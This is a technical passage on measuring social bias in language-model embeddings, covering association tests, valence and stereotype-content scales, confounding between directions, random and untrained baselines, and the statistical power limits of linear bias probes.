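The job direction needed a name because PCA found it without labels. A researcher can avoid this step by choosing words for the two ends in advance. The best-known tests that do this are the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT; Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) and its sentence version, the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT; May et al., 2019).

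Both follow a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test, in which people pair pleasant words more readily with European American names than with African American names. WEAT replaces the speed of people's responses with cosine similarity. It takes two sets of targets, X and Y (such as two sets of names), and two sets of attributes, A and B (such as pleasant and unpleasant words). The association of a target w is its average cosine with the words in A minus its average cosine with the words in B.

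Nothing in this definition mentions a direction, but it contains one:

1. Write ŵ for w divided by its length, and â and b̂ for the attribute vectors divided by theirs. The cosine of w and a is then the dot product ŵ·â.
2. The average of ŵ·â over A equals ŵ·(average of â), because the dot product can be taken before or after averaging. The same holds for B.
3. The association is therefore s(w) = ŵ·(average of â − average of b̂) = ŵ·δ, where δ is the difference between two mean vectors.
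4. Dividing δ by its length gives a unit vector, so s(w) is the projection score of ŵ along that direction, multiplied by the length of δ.

SEAT uses the embeddings of short sentences such as "This is Mary" instead of word vectors, but the algebra is the same. If surgeon and judge are the attributes A, and cleaner and porter are B, the direction is (0.858, 0.514), almost the same as the PCA direction. The two could differ more with real data. Unlike the ordinary difference of group means, this direction doesn't depend on the lengths of the vectors.

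The effect size compares the two groups of targets:

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

The length of δ cancels in this fraction, and so does any constant added to all the scores. For example, if two western countries have associations of 0.4 and 0.2 and two eastern ones have 0.1 and −0.1, the group averages differ by 0.3. The standard deviation of all four is 0.18, so d is 1.66.

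The standard deviation covers both groups together, so it includes the gap between them, and d therefore can't exceed 2 when the groups are equally large. d is then exactly twice the point-biserial correlation between group membership and the scores, which is 0.83 here.

A permutation test then gives the p-value. It divides the targets into two groups in every possible way, or in a large random sample of ways, and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. Four countries can be divided in only six ways, and the real division has the largest difference, so the p-value is 1/6, the lowest possible with four countries. The effect size of 1.66 is therefore not significant. Two groups of eight can be divided in 12,870 ways, which allows much lower p-values.

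Libovický's question fits this design, with high-prestige jobs as A, low-prestige jobs as B and two groups of countries as the targets. But the labels would then determine the direction. Because a direction chosen using labels can separate even random vectors, it would have to be tested on jobs left out of A and B.

### A valence scale for the word "person"

The association test works less well when cosines are a poor measure of meaning. *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context* (Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan, 2023) therefore keeps the test's effect size but replaces its direction. The paper studies valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant people find a word or a group, in five language models. Its vectors represent single words in context, not whole sentences.

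They rejected principal components because a few positions in such vectors hold very large numbers that often have nothing to do with meaning but could determine the first component. Instead, they trained a linear classifier to separate 25 pleasant words, such as *caress*, *rainbow* and *family*, from 25 unpleasant ones, such as *filth*, *divorce* and *prison*. The classifier was max-margin, meaning that it looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. They used the direction perpendicular to this boundary as the valence scale.

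The four jobs show how this differs from PCA. Only the two jobs closest to the boundary, judge (2, 2) and cleaner (−2, −1), determine the widest gap. The difference between them is (4, 3), so the max-margin direction is (0.8, 0.6). Now suppose every vector has a third number, unrelated to prestige, that is 50 for surgeon and cleaner and −50 for judge and porter. PCA's direction would follow the third number almost exactly. The classifier's direction would be about (0.93, 0.37, −0.01), which still separates the jobs correctly.

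To validate the scale, Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues correlated the models' scores for 399 words with people's ratings of how pleasant the words are. In the top layer of GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.81 with the new direction and 0.56 with cosine similarity. The top layer is the last stage of processing, where the surrounding words have changed a word's vector the most. In GPT-Neo's middle layers both methods worked well, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.81 in layer 16. The comparison doesn't include PCA, so the case against principal components depends on the argument about large numbers.

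To test for bias, the researchers took 12 pairs of opposites, such as young and old or Christian and Muslim, and put one word from each pair before "person". This produced all 4,096 possible phrases, such as "a young thin … male person". They then projected the vector of the final word, "person", onto the valence direction. Any change in its score has to come from the words before it. For each pair, the effect size compares the 2,048 phrases containing one word with the 2,048 containing its opposite. A positive value means that "person" scores as more pleasant with the first word of the pair.

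The table gives the agreement with human ratings in the top layer and the effect sizes for four pairs.

| Model | Agreement, classifier | Agreement, cosine | Cisgender or transgender | Affluent or destitute | Heterosexual or homosexual | Smart or stupid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.34 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 1.10 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| RoBERTa | 0.48 | 0.33 | 1.22 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
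| T5 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| XLNet | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Average | | | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The paper highlights gender identity (0.60), social class (0.48) and sexual orientation (0.42) as the strongest biases. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Because the groups are the same size, halving these figures gives correlations of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.21. On average, each pair therefore accounts for about 4% to 9% of the variance in the scores of "person".

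The averages hide large differences between models. Most of the 0.60 for gender identity comes from ALBERT and RoBERTa, while the other three models have effects of 0.24 or less. For other pairs, the sign of the effect depends on the model. "Young" is more pleasant than "old" in three models and clearly less pleasant in two. "Male" is slightly more pleasant than "female" in three, but T5 has an effect of −0.93. The results for sexual orientation are the most consistent, since all five effects are positive and four are at least 0.35.

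Comparing "smart" with "stupid" can test the scale itself, because a valence scale that works for "person" should rate a smart person as more pleasant than a stupid one. The scale does this in GPT-Neo, RoBERTa and XLNet, but not in ALBERT or T5. T5's direction closely matches people's ratings of isolated words, so the problem seems to arise when the scale is transferred from single words to "person" at the end of a long phrase. ALBERT's effect of 1.34 for gender identity is the largest in the study, but it is hard to interpret because the same scale cannot distinguish smart people from stupid ones.

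The choice of words also affects the results. "Destitute" and "ignorant" are unpleasant by definition, so some of the effect for class and education comes from what the words mean. The researchers chose "ignorant" to balance word frequencies, because "uneducated" is about ten times rarer than "educated" in books. They could not do this for "cisgender", which is about 20 times rarer than "transgender". The p-values don't help with these problems, since with 4,096 phrases even an effect of 0.09 is significant.

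The words always appeared in the same order because testing every order would have taken about two trillion sentences. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues did test every order in a smaller experiment with GPT-Neo, which used only five pairs (race, sex, religion, gender identity and sexual orientation) and produced 3,840 phrases. Among the most unpleasant tenth, 99.7% contained "homosexual" and 93% contained "transgender", compared with 50% if the words had no effect. GPT-Neo's effect size for gender identity in the main experiment was only 0.24, so the gender identity association looks far stronger in shorter phrases with varied word order.

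### Warmth and competence in twelve models

Valence puts every group on one scale, but many stereotypes are mixed, and people may think of a group as kind but not very capable. *Profiling Bias in LLMs* (Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the stereotype content model from social psychology, whose two main dimensions are warmth and competence. Warmth consists of sociability and morality, and competence consists of ability and agency. The paper adds scales for status, politics and religion.

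Each scale is the average vector of its high-end words minus the average vector of its low-end words. The sociability scale uses 43 high words, such as "friendliness", and 42 low words, such as "distant". For each word, the researchers had a language model write up to five example sentences that contained no names or gendered pronouns, then averaged the word's vectors over these sentences and all layers of the model under study.

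Schuster and colleagues scored each word by calculating how much of each direction, warmth and competence, is needed to rebuild its vector as closely as possible. They did not use plain dot products because the two scales overlap. Suppose the warmth direction is (1, 0) and the competence direction is (0.6, 0.8). A word at (1, 0) has a dot product of 0.6 with competence, although its vector consists entirely of warmth. Their method gives the word 1 for warmth and 0 for competence. This matters for warmth and competence because most words for either quality are also pleasant.

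To test the scales, the researchers scored additional dictionary words and checked whether each score had the right sign. Accuracy for competence was between 67% and 84% in 11 of the models but only 33% in GPT-Neo-125M, a smaller version of GPT-Neo, because its scores were not centred on zero. About a third of the additional competence words belong to the low end, so a model gets 33% if nearly all its scores are negative. When the researchers subtracted the average score before checking the signs, GPT-Neo-125M's accuracy rose to 71%.

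GPT-2 and Gemma-2B had some of the better figures, 66% for warmth and 67% for competence, but the same calculation shows that they would score about the same by calling every word cold and competent. These two models also improved after centring. The best raw results, 83% for warmth and 84% for competence from OLMo-1B, are well above this baseline.

The centre doesn't affect the comparison between genders, since it shifts all names equally. Schuster and colleagues put 100 common American names for women and 100 for men into neutral sentences such as "This is [NAME]". Women's names scored higher on warmth in all 12 models, and men's names scored higher on competence in most of them. In GPT-Neo-125M, women's names scored higher on both qualities, and in OLMo there was no significant difference in competence.

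| Part of the scale | Names that scored higher | Models with this result |
|---|---|---|
| Sociability | women's | 10 of 12 |
| Morality | women's | 11 of 12 |
| Ability | men's | 9 of 12 |
| Agency | men's | 7 of 12 |
| Status | men's | 6 of 12 |

This is far more consistent than the valence study's results. The scales use many more words, the sentences are simpler, and each gender has 100 names instead of one adjective. The method also averages over all layers, which makes it less dependent on any single layer. In some models, the gender difference in the first or last layer was the reverse of the difference in the model as a whole.

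The results were weaker for nine pairs of gendered words, such as woman and man or aunt and uncle. Most differences were in the same direction as for the names, but few were significant. In the four Llama models, for example, only the difference in warmth was significant. With only nine pairs, the test may have been too small to detect differences in competence. Names also suggest age, ethnicity and class, so these, rather than gender, could explain some of the differences between the two lists of names.

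## Checking that the score measures the bias it is named after

Women's names may score higher on a warmth scale because the model associates women with warmth, or because it associates them with pleasant things in general. We can't tell which from the score alone, because the directions for different properties overlap, so moving an item along one usually moves it along others too.

### How one direction picks up another

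Let m and n be unit vectors whose cosine is c. An item with vector x scores n·x along n. If the item moves one unit along m, its vector becomes x + m and its score becomes n·(x + m) = n·x + c.

For example, the direction m = (1, 0) might represent pleasantness and n = (0.5, 0.866) prestige. Their cosine is 0.5, so moving a job's embedding one unit along the pleasantness direction also raises its prestige score by half a unit, even if the job's actual prestige stays the same.

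How much this distorts the scores depends on how the items vary. If they vary equally in every direction, pleasantness accounts for 0.5² = 25% of the variance in the prestige scores. If instead their variance is 9 along the pleasantness direction m and 1 at right angles to it, with no correlation between the two, pleasantness contributes 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 to the variance of the prestige scores and everything else contributes 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. Pleasantness then accounts for 75%. With a cosine of 0.3 instead of 0.5, it would still account for 47%.

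### Twenty-eight scales, three main components

Psychologists found in the 1950s that people's ratings of words on dozens of scales mostly reflect three dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) looked for the same structure in language models.

The human ratings come from a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated words on scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, with about 24 people rating each word on each scale. The analysis covers 301 words and 28 scales. The direction for each scale is the average of the vector differences between ten pairs of antonyms, with each difference first scaled to length 1. A language model looks up these vectors for its input words before any processing, so they represent single words, not sentences. The main results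 are for three sizes of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The patterns were similar but somewhat weaker in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

The projection scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Kozlowski and colleagues then ran PCA on the table of 301 words and 28 scores. The first three components explained 40% to 55% of the variance. If the scales were independent, three components would explain about 11%, or slightly more because of chance variation among 301 words. In every size of Gemma, bad–good had the largest weight in the first component. The second component was closer to vibrancy than to potency, and blank–colourful and bland–savoury had the largest weights in it. The third roughly matched activity.

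The directions overlap less than you might expect from these percentages. Many pairs have a cosine below 0.05, and many others lie between 0.1 and 0.3. But even this much overlap affects the models' responses. Kozlowski and colleagues moved a word's vector along one direction by 35% of its length, restored the original length, and asked the model about the word on a different scale. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful", for instance, also made the model more likely to associate it with kindness. These side effects were proportional to the cosine between the two directions. In the smallest model, they averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs.

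A score named "prestige", "morality" or "competence" may largely be a general good–bad score. Surgeons and ditch diggers differ in prestige, but the words people use about their work probably also differ in pleasantness. The verbs used to compute Schramowski's moral direction have the same problem, since "hug" and "murder" differ in pleasantness as well as morality.

A score can agree with human ratings without measuring the bias it is named after. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) compares moral scores from word embeddings with people's valence ratings of nearly 14,000 English nouns, and treats the significant correlations as support for the method. But a scale that measured only valence, rather than morality, would pass this test at least as easily.

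Two groups can have similar scores but different stereotypes. According to *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (2024), Americans rate nurses and doctors as about equally warm and competent, but warmth is more typical of the nurse stereotype and competence is more typical of the doctor stereotype.

### When the overlap matches people's judgements

People's judgements overlap too, so overlap isn't necessarily an error. Kozlowski and colleagues correlated every pair of scales in the survey and did the same for the models' scores. In the medium-sized Gemma, the two sets of correlations agreed at 0.82. The cosines between the directions agreed with the survey correlations at 0.76, so the overlap doesn't come only from the choice of words.

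They also tried removing the overlap by whitening the vectors. Whitening stretches and compresses the embedding space until the vectors vary equally in every direction and no two coordinates correlate. It lowered the average correlation with people's ratings by about 20%. If people partly judge prestige by whether a job seems good, removing goodness from the scale will make it match their ratings less well.

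Grammar and morality are a better test of whether overlap can be an error, since people judge them separately. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 17 sentences about good, neutral and bad actions and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. About 41 people rated each of the 68 sentences for morality, and another group rated them for grammar. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.05.

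They then scored the sentences with OpenAI's encoder text-embedding-3-large. For each direction, they subtracted the embeddings of phrases like "unethical" or "ungrammatical" from those of their opposites.

| Direction | Correlation with human morality ratings | Correlation with human grammar ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Grammaticality | 0.68 | 0.14 |

The "grammaticality" direction measures morality in these sentences. Its correlation with the grammar ratings would have to reach 0.24 to be significant. The grammaticality and morality directions correlated at 0.58, while a control direction for physical movement correlated with each of them at only 0.04. The sentences' scores on the two directions correlated at 0.80, probably because their embeddings vary much more with content than with grammar. An encoder from Google gave similar results.

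If the sentences about good actions had also been the correctly written ones, the grammaticality direction would have looked valid. Cho and colleagues detected the problem only because they varied the two properties independently. However, they found no overlap between morality and economic value in the OpenAI encoder (−0.06).

In generative models, reducing the overlap sometimes helped. Reversing the morality component of Qwen 2.5 7B's internal vectors raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, depending on the layer. This can be reconciled with the whitening result, since people do connect kindness with softness but don't think a watch costs less because someone nearby did something cruel. The useful comparison is therefore between the overlap in the embeddings and the overlap in people's ratings of the same items. For job prestige,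 this means collecting ratings of both prestige and pleasantness for all 60 titles.

### Can one axis represent morality?

Even without a general good–bad component, a property like morality may need more than one direction. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested this in OLMo, a family of open language models from the research institute Ai2. The study uses moral foundations theory, which divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty.

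For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe to separate 32 morally loaded sentences from neutral partners of similar length, structure and topic. The probes used the average of each sentence's word vectors. In the smallest model, the average cosine between the six probes' directions was 0.22 to 0.27, depending on the layer, so the directions are clearly distinct but share a common component.

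For comparison, six probes built in the same way for non-moral properties, including tense, topic and sentiment, had an average cosine of 0.013. But the average rose to 0.53 when Reblitz-Richardson contrasted six non-moral kinds of sentence with one shared set of 40 neutral sentences. Using the same neutral sentences for several scales can therefore produce more overlap than the moral foundations have.

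The result also depends on the method. In the first layer, the average cosine for the moral foundations was 0.41 with differences of group means and 0.22 with probes. PCA of the pair differences found directions largely unrelated to those from either method. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to the small number of pairs, but another possible explanation is that the software first subtracted the average difference, as standard PCA does.

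If every pair of the six foundation directions has a cosine of 0.26, the single moral axis closest to all of them is their average, and its cosine with each one is √((1 + 5 × 0.26) / 6) = 0.62. If the sentence vectors varied equally in all directions, this axis would explain only 0.62² = 38% of the variance along any one foundation's direction. Moving a sentence one unit towards either loyalty or care raises its score by 0.62, so the score can't show which foundation is involved. The axis is also a poor summary when foundations conflict, as when someone reports a friend's crime.

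These probes separate moral sentences from neutral ones, not right from wrong. The shared component could represent moral subject matter, or just the emotional charge that moral sentences tend to have. Reblitz-Richardson does not determine which, because the comparison included no emotional but non-moral sentences.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, found more sharing between moral judgements and other kinds of judgement. They tested 14 language models on 227 pairs of phrases, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs differed morally, some by another standard, such as etiquette or prudence, and some only described better and worse things or situations. In all 14 models, adding one direction to the internal vector moved all three kinds of judgement alike. But when asked what standard a pair involved, the models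 gave the highest probability to the annotators' answer in 81% to 92% of cases.

So these models distinguish moral questions from questions of etiquette but use much of the same processing to judge good and bad in both. If sentence encoders work similarly, a direction computed from good and bad actions will mostly be the one shared by both kinds of question. It could still rank actions well, but a high score for a social group would be weak evidence of a specifically moral stereotype.

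### Scores have no natural zero or unit

The zero point of a projection score depends on the chosen centre, and its unit depends on the encoder. Even the typical size of a cosine depends on the number of dimensions.

Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a direct bias of 0.08 in Google News embeddings, where direct bias is the average absolute cosine between occupations and a gender direction. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, trained word embeddings of different sizes on the same 23,000 Wikipedia articles and found that direct bias fell towards zero as they added dimensions. The order of the occupations was fairly stable from 128 dimensions upwards.

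The text was the same every time, so its stereotypes could not have changed. Random pairs of words also became less similar, which suggests the fall comes from the geometry. As *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one has mean zero and variance 1/P in P dimensions. The average absolute cosine is therefore about 0.8/√P, or 0.14 with 32 dimensions, 0.07 with 128 and 0.03 with 768. A direct bias of 0.05 is below the chance level in 128 dimensions and well above it in 768.

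This makes comparisons between encoders risky. Mirzaev and colleagues found that the number of dimensions often affected direct bias more than the choice of text did, and that Twitter's rank among the texts changed with the number of dimensions. The choice of words adds uncertainty too. When they resampled the word lists, the difference in bias between embeddings from Reddit's politics and pictures forums was probably not significant, but embeddings from a programming forum still scored as more biased than those from the politics forum.

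Association tests have a similar problem. Schröder and colleagues prove that the association scores of single words can't be compared in size across tests. Effect sizes can be compared, but they can differ from zero even when the embeddings are unbiased by the paper's definition. Like a correlation, an effect size doesn't show how large the differences are, so it helps to also report the raw difference and the difference that random directions produce in the same encoder.

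### Random directions, shuffled labels and untrained encoders

To get such a baseline, the researcher projects the items onto several thousand random directions and counts how many do as well as the fitted direction.

Passing this test isn't enough, because random directions can be too easy to beat. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a random direction fell three to four orders of magnitude below every direction built from real text, though that experiment studied a language model's trained parameters rather than embeddings. Directions fitted on other prompts are therefore a stricter baseline.

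Shuffling the labels tests whether the link between the direction and its name could be due to chance. If the labels were used to compute the direction, the researcher has to recompute it after every shuffle, because a direction computed from shuffled labels can separate even meaningless groups to some extent. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) studies a direction that runs from small-scale to large-scale social roles, using 75 roles in five levels. Shuffling the labels while keeping the original scores gave strong evidence that the direction follows the order of the levels. The evidence was weaker when the direction was recomputed after each of 20,000 shuffles. The top two levels were not significantly separated in any of the tests.

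With PCA directions, the original scores can be kept when the labels are shuffled. But if the researcher chose the sign that gave the better accuracy, they have to choose it again in the same way after every shuffle.

Neither baseline shows whether the encoder learned an association or whether the words in the prompts already separate the items. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) addresses this by comparing a trained model with 100 copies that have random parameters. An untrained network still produces similar vectors for sentences that share words, so linear probes can find structure in those vectors. For sentiment in BERT, the relevant measure is the trained model's improvement over the untrained copies, not over guessing.

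Libovický's job titles would suit this test because the two lists differ in length and vocabulary. If an untrained copy of LaBSE separated the lists with 75% accuracy, much of the trained encoder's 88% accuracy could come from the wording of the titles.

### Control items and rival scales

Control items have no social content but vary in the property that might be confused with bias. For a prestige scale, these could be sentences about sunny and rainy weather or fresh and spoiled food. If sunny weather scores close to surgeons and rainy weather close to janitors, the scale at least partly measures pleasantness (valence). Cho and colleagues checked their directions in language models against animal sizes, the temperatures of US states and the wetness of weather, and found no significant correlation with any of these properties. Such controls show that a direction doesn't track every ordered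 property, but they can't detect valence, because large animals are not generally more pleasant than small ones.

Controls should also resemble the social items in other ways. Liga and colleagues found that the model components they studied had about a fifth more influence on judgements of conduct than on judgements of things. They then added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is at issue, and found that at least half of the difference depended on whether a phrase was about a person or a thing. For the prestige scale, sentences about people enjoying a holiday or catching a cold would be better controls than sentences about the weather.

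Sometimes the best baseline is a closely related social category. A direction named after a moral foundation, for example, should separate cruelty from bad manners. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) includes scenarios about social norms and counts how often moral posts score below them on a moral direction.

A researcher can also choose jobs whose prestige and pleasantness vary independently, as morality and grammar did in the 68 sentences. The scores in this example are invented.

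| | Pleasant associations | Unpleasant associations |
|---|---|---|
| High prestige | children's doctor: 6 | trauma surgeon: 0 |
| Low prestige | ice-cream seller: 2 | slaughterhouse worker: −4 |

The high-prestige jobs average 3 and the low-prestige ones −1, a difference of 4. The pleasant jobs average 4 and the unpleasant ones −2, a difference of 6. The scale therefore responds more to pleasantness than to prestige. A researcher who compared only children's doctors with slaughterhouse workers would see a gap of 10 and might attribute all of it to prestige.

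To check whether a direction measures prestige, a researcher can compare it with directions fitted to other scales. The researcher fits one direction to the jobs' prestige ratings, another to their pleasantness ratings and a third to the length of their titles, then tests all three on jobs left out of the fitting. If the pleasantness direction predicts the prestige of these jobs as well as the prestige direction does, the researcher has little reason to prefer the name "prestige". All three directions should be fitted with the same method, because the choice of method affects how much they overlap.

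*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) recommends two regressions. The first predicts the score from nuisance properties such as topic, length and style. The second tests whether adding the score to a model that already includes these properties improves its predictions of human labels. The paper also reviews 17 influential papers that measure social concepts in text, and none of them fully ruled out that its score measured a nuisance property.

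In Li and colleagues' example, a score based on sentence embeddings estimated whether online comments expressed gratitude. Topic alone explained 78% of the score's variance, and length and style explained 2%. Adding the score to the nuisance properties raised the accuracy of predicting people's labels from 0.966 to 0.983, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But Li and colleagues measured topic by the frequencies of words, including words like "thanks" that are legitimate evidence of gratitude, so the 78% doesn't prove that the score measures the wrong thing. Researchers have to decide which properties count as nuisances before running the regression, and the result depends on that decision.

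With only one rival property, a partial correlation is simpler. Suppose the job scores correlate at 0.7 with prestige ratings and at 0.8 with pleasantness ratings, and the two ratings correlate with each other at 0.7. The correlation with prestige after controlling for pleasantness is (0.7 − 0.8 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.7²)) = 0.33, while the correlation with pleasantness after controlling for prestige is 0.61. Most of the scores' apparent relationship with prestige could therefore be due to pleasantness.

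Partial correlations can remove too little or too much. If only a few people rated each job, the pleasantness ratings will be noisy and some of the effect of pleasantness will remain. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) reports a similar problem in chemistry, where directions for chemical properties were corrected for confounding properties but still overlapped with those confounders more than random directions did. But people may also respect some jobs partly because the work seems pleasant, and controlling for pleasantness would then remove part of prestige itself.

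## Judging a null result

When a test finds no difference between groups, the encoder may have no such bias, or the test may have been too weak to detect it. For example, in three of Libovický's four encoders, the job scale had no consistent link with countries' wealth, but we can't tell from his averages how strong a link the test could have missed.

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) answers a similar question for linear probes. Each probe uses a text's vector to predict which of two groups, such as men or women, the text belongs to. It learns to do this from labelled examples.

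### The best possible AUC

A probe gives every text a score. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random text from the first group scores higher than a random text from the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

In Hai and Li's model, the best possible AUC depends on the class separation s and the marked fraction α. The class separation is the Mahalanobis distance between the average vectors of the two groups. It measures distance in standard deviations within a group, so directions in which texts from the same group vary a lot get less weight. The marked fraction is the share of texts that mention a group. "The man works as a doctor" is marked, while "The person works as a doctor" is not. Unmarked texts also have a group label, but Hai and Li assume that the vectors of unmarked texts contain no information about it and lie halfway between the two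 groups.

If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each cluster, marked texts from the two groups average s/2 and −s/2, and unmarked texts average 0. The difference between two random scores has a standard deviation of √2. So if the averages are g apart, the text from the first group scores higher with probability Φ(g/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. Drawing one text from each group can have three outcomes:

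| Texts that mention a group | How often this happens | Gap between the averages | Chance that the first group's text scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | α² | s | Φ(s/√2) |
| Only one | 2α(1−α) | s/2 | Φ(s/(2√2)) |
| Neither | (1−α)² | 0 | 1/2 |

Multiplying the second column by the fourth and adding up the rows gives the formula:

best AUC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1−α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1−α)²/2

With α = 1, only the first term remains, which is 0.998 at s = 4 and rounds to 1.00 for any larger s. With α = 0.3 and a large s, both values of Φ are close to 1, so the best AUC is 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755. The limit is this low because neither text mentions a group in 49% of the pairs, and the probe performs at chance on those.

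An AUC of about 0.76 could therefore come from two groups that lie far apart but appear in only 30% of the texts, or from two groups that appear in every text but overlap heavily (s = 1).

### Same models, different scores

Hai and Li tested BERT, Qwen2.5-7B (an open model from Alibaba) and four sizes of GPT-2 on gender, race, religion and age. They averaged the word vectors from a middle layer to get a simple sentence embedding, although none of the six models is a trained sentence encoder. For each attribute, they wrote 340 minimal pairs (sentences that differ only in the group they mention).

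On the minimal pairs, the AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. The researchers then tested the same models on sets of 300 texts in which only 30% mentioned a group and the rest had random labels. The AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. These values are slightly below the limit of 0.755 because a probe trained on a few hundred texts doesn't find the best direction exactly.

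Separation also varied widely among the cases with perfect scores, from s = 8.3 for gender in Qwen to s = 39.8 for age in the largest GPT-2. Part of this separation comes from the templates. When Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase the sentences, s fell by about half or more, and for gender in Qwen it dropped to 2.8. Effects measured with templates are therefore likely to be smaller in ordinary text.

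To test the formula, they measured s on the minimal pairs and predicted the AUC at nine marked fractions. The average error was 0.015 for a typical combination and 0.048 for the worst. The formula gives almost the same curve for every s above about 6, so this test mainly confirms the role of α. More flexible classifiers did no better than the linear probe. In the median comparison, a small neural network scored 0.015 lower and a kernel classifier 0.068 lower.

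### The detection limit

Even if the labels are unrelated to the vectors, the AUC will rarely be exactly 0.5. With n texts divided equally between two groups, its standard deviation is about 1/√(3n), which is 0.033 for 300 texts. To be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, the AUC has to exceed 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.033 = 0.555.

When s is large, the best AUC exceeds 0.5 by α(2−α)/2, which is slightly less than α. The best AUC therefore reaches 0.555 when 5% to 6% of the texts mention a group, or 15 to 18 texts out of 300. With fewer such texts, the test will usually find nothing, however far apart the groups lie.

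At this limit, even the best probe would produce a significant result only half the time. A test's power is its probability of detecting a real effect, and researchers usually aim for 80%. By the same formula, reaching 80% requires a marked fraction of about 9%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives an example in which a comparison of two systems has a power of over 80% with 100 raters but only about 30% with 25. When a small sample gives a test low power, the differences that do reach significance also tend to be exaggerated.

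Repeating a measurement on the same texts does not add power. Hai and Li trained each probe on four fifths of the texts, scored the remaining fifth, and rotated the held-out fifth until every text had a score. They did this five times with different random splits. An early version of their analysis treated the five results as independent, which divides the standard deviation by √5. When they ran this test on pure noise, it gave a false positive in 22% to 32% of cases instead of 5%, and in 37% when the sample contained duplicated texts.

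Counting the five splits as one measurement still gave a false positive rate of 7% to 11%, because the probes within a split share most of their training texts. Hai and Li therefore required results to be 40% further from 0.5, which reduced the rate to between 2% and 4%. With this stricter test, the limit for 300 texts rises from 5% or 6% to about 8%, and reaching 80% power requires about 12%.

Templates and languages can create the same problem. Measuring the same thing k times, with an average correlation of ρ between measurements, is equivalent to only k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent measurements. With a correlation of 0.5, results in 13 languages are equivalent to fewer than two independent results. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect a language model's judgements, applies this correction to 8,387 bias scores from 63 items. The correlation within an item was only 0.066,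 but the corrected sample size was equivalent to about 870 independent scores.

### What carries over to dominant directions

Chance variation affects a dominant direction as much as a trained probe. Dilution by unmarked texts matters less, because every template names a country or a job, so α is 1. The small number of items is a bigger problem. With 21 formerly communist countries and 21 others, the AUC has a standard deviation of 0.09 by chance. A two-sided test reaches 80% power only when the true AUC is about 0.75, meaning a country from one group outranks a country from the other in three out of four pairs.

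The formula for the best AUC applies only to the best direction, which requires labels to find. For any other direction, the formula needs the separation along that direction in place of s. If texts within a group vary equally in every direction, this separation is s times the cosine of the angle between the direction and the line joining the two group averages. With s = 8 and α = 1, the AUC is 1.00 for a cosine of 1, 0.71 for a cosine of 0.1 and 0.50 for a cosine of 0. Adding more texts will not make the group difference detectable along a direction at right angles to it.

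Hai and Li also tried to predict without labels how difficult a bias would be to detect. Their index is the explained variance of the first component minus the average share per component. A higher index would mean an easier task if the difference between the groups were the main source of variation. But across the 24 combinations, the rank correlation between the index and the AUC was between −0.34 and 0.36, depending on the marked fraction. The corresponding correlation for s, which is measured with labels, was 0.85 at α = 0.3.

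The index failed because other differences between the sentences dominated the variance. Combining the index with the marked fraction in the formula gave a correlation of 0.88 across all fractions, but the marked fraction probably accounts for most of that. So a high explained variance doesn't make a null result about a particular group more credible.

### Mentioning women and stereotyping them

An AUC of 1.000 on minimal pairs shows that the vectors differ when a sentence mentions a woman instead of a man. That difference follows from the definitions of the words, unlike a link between women and nursing in sentences that don't mention gender.

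Hai and Li tested for such stereotypes too. They took the probe trained on sentences about men and women and applied it, as a projection probe, to sentences like "The person works as a nurse". The sentences covered 16 professions, nine dominated by men in the United States and seven by women. The AUC for separating the two kinds of profession ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 across models.

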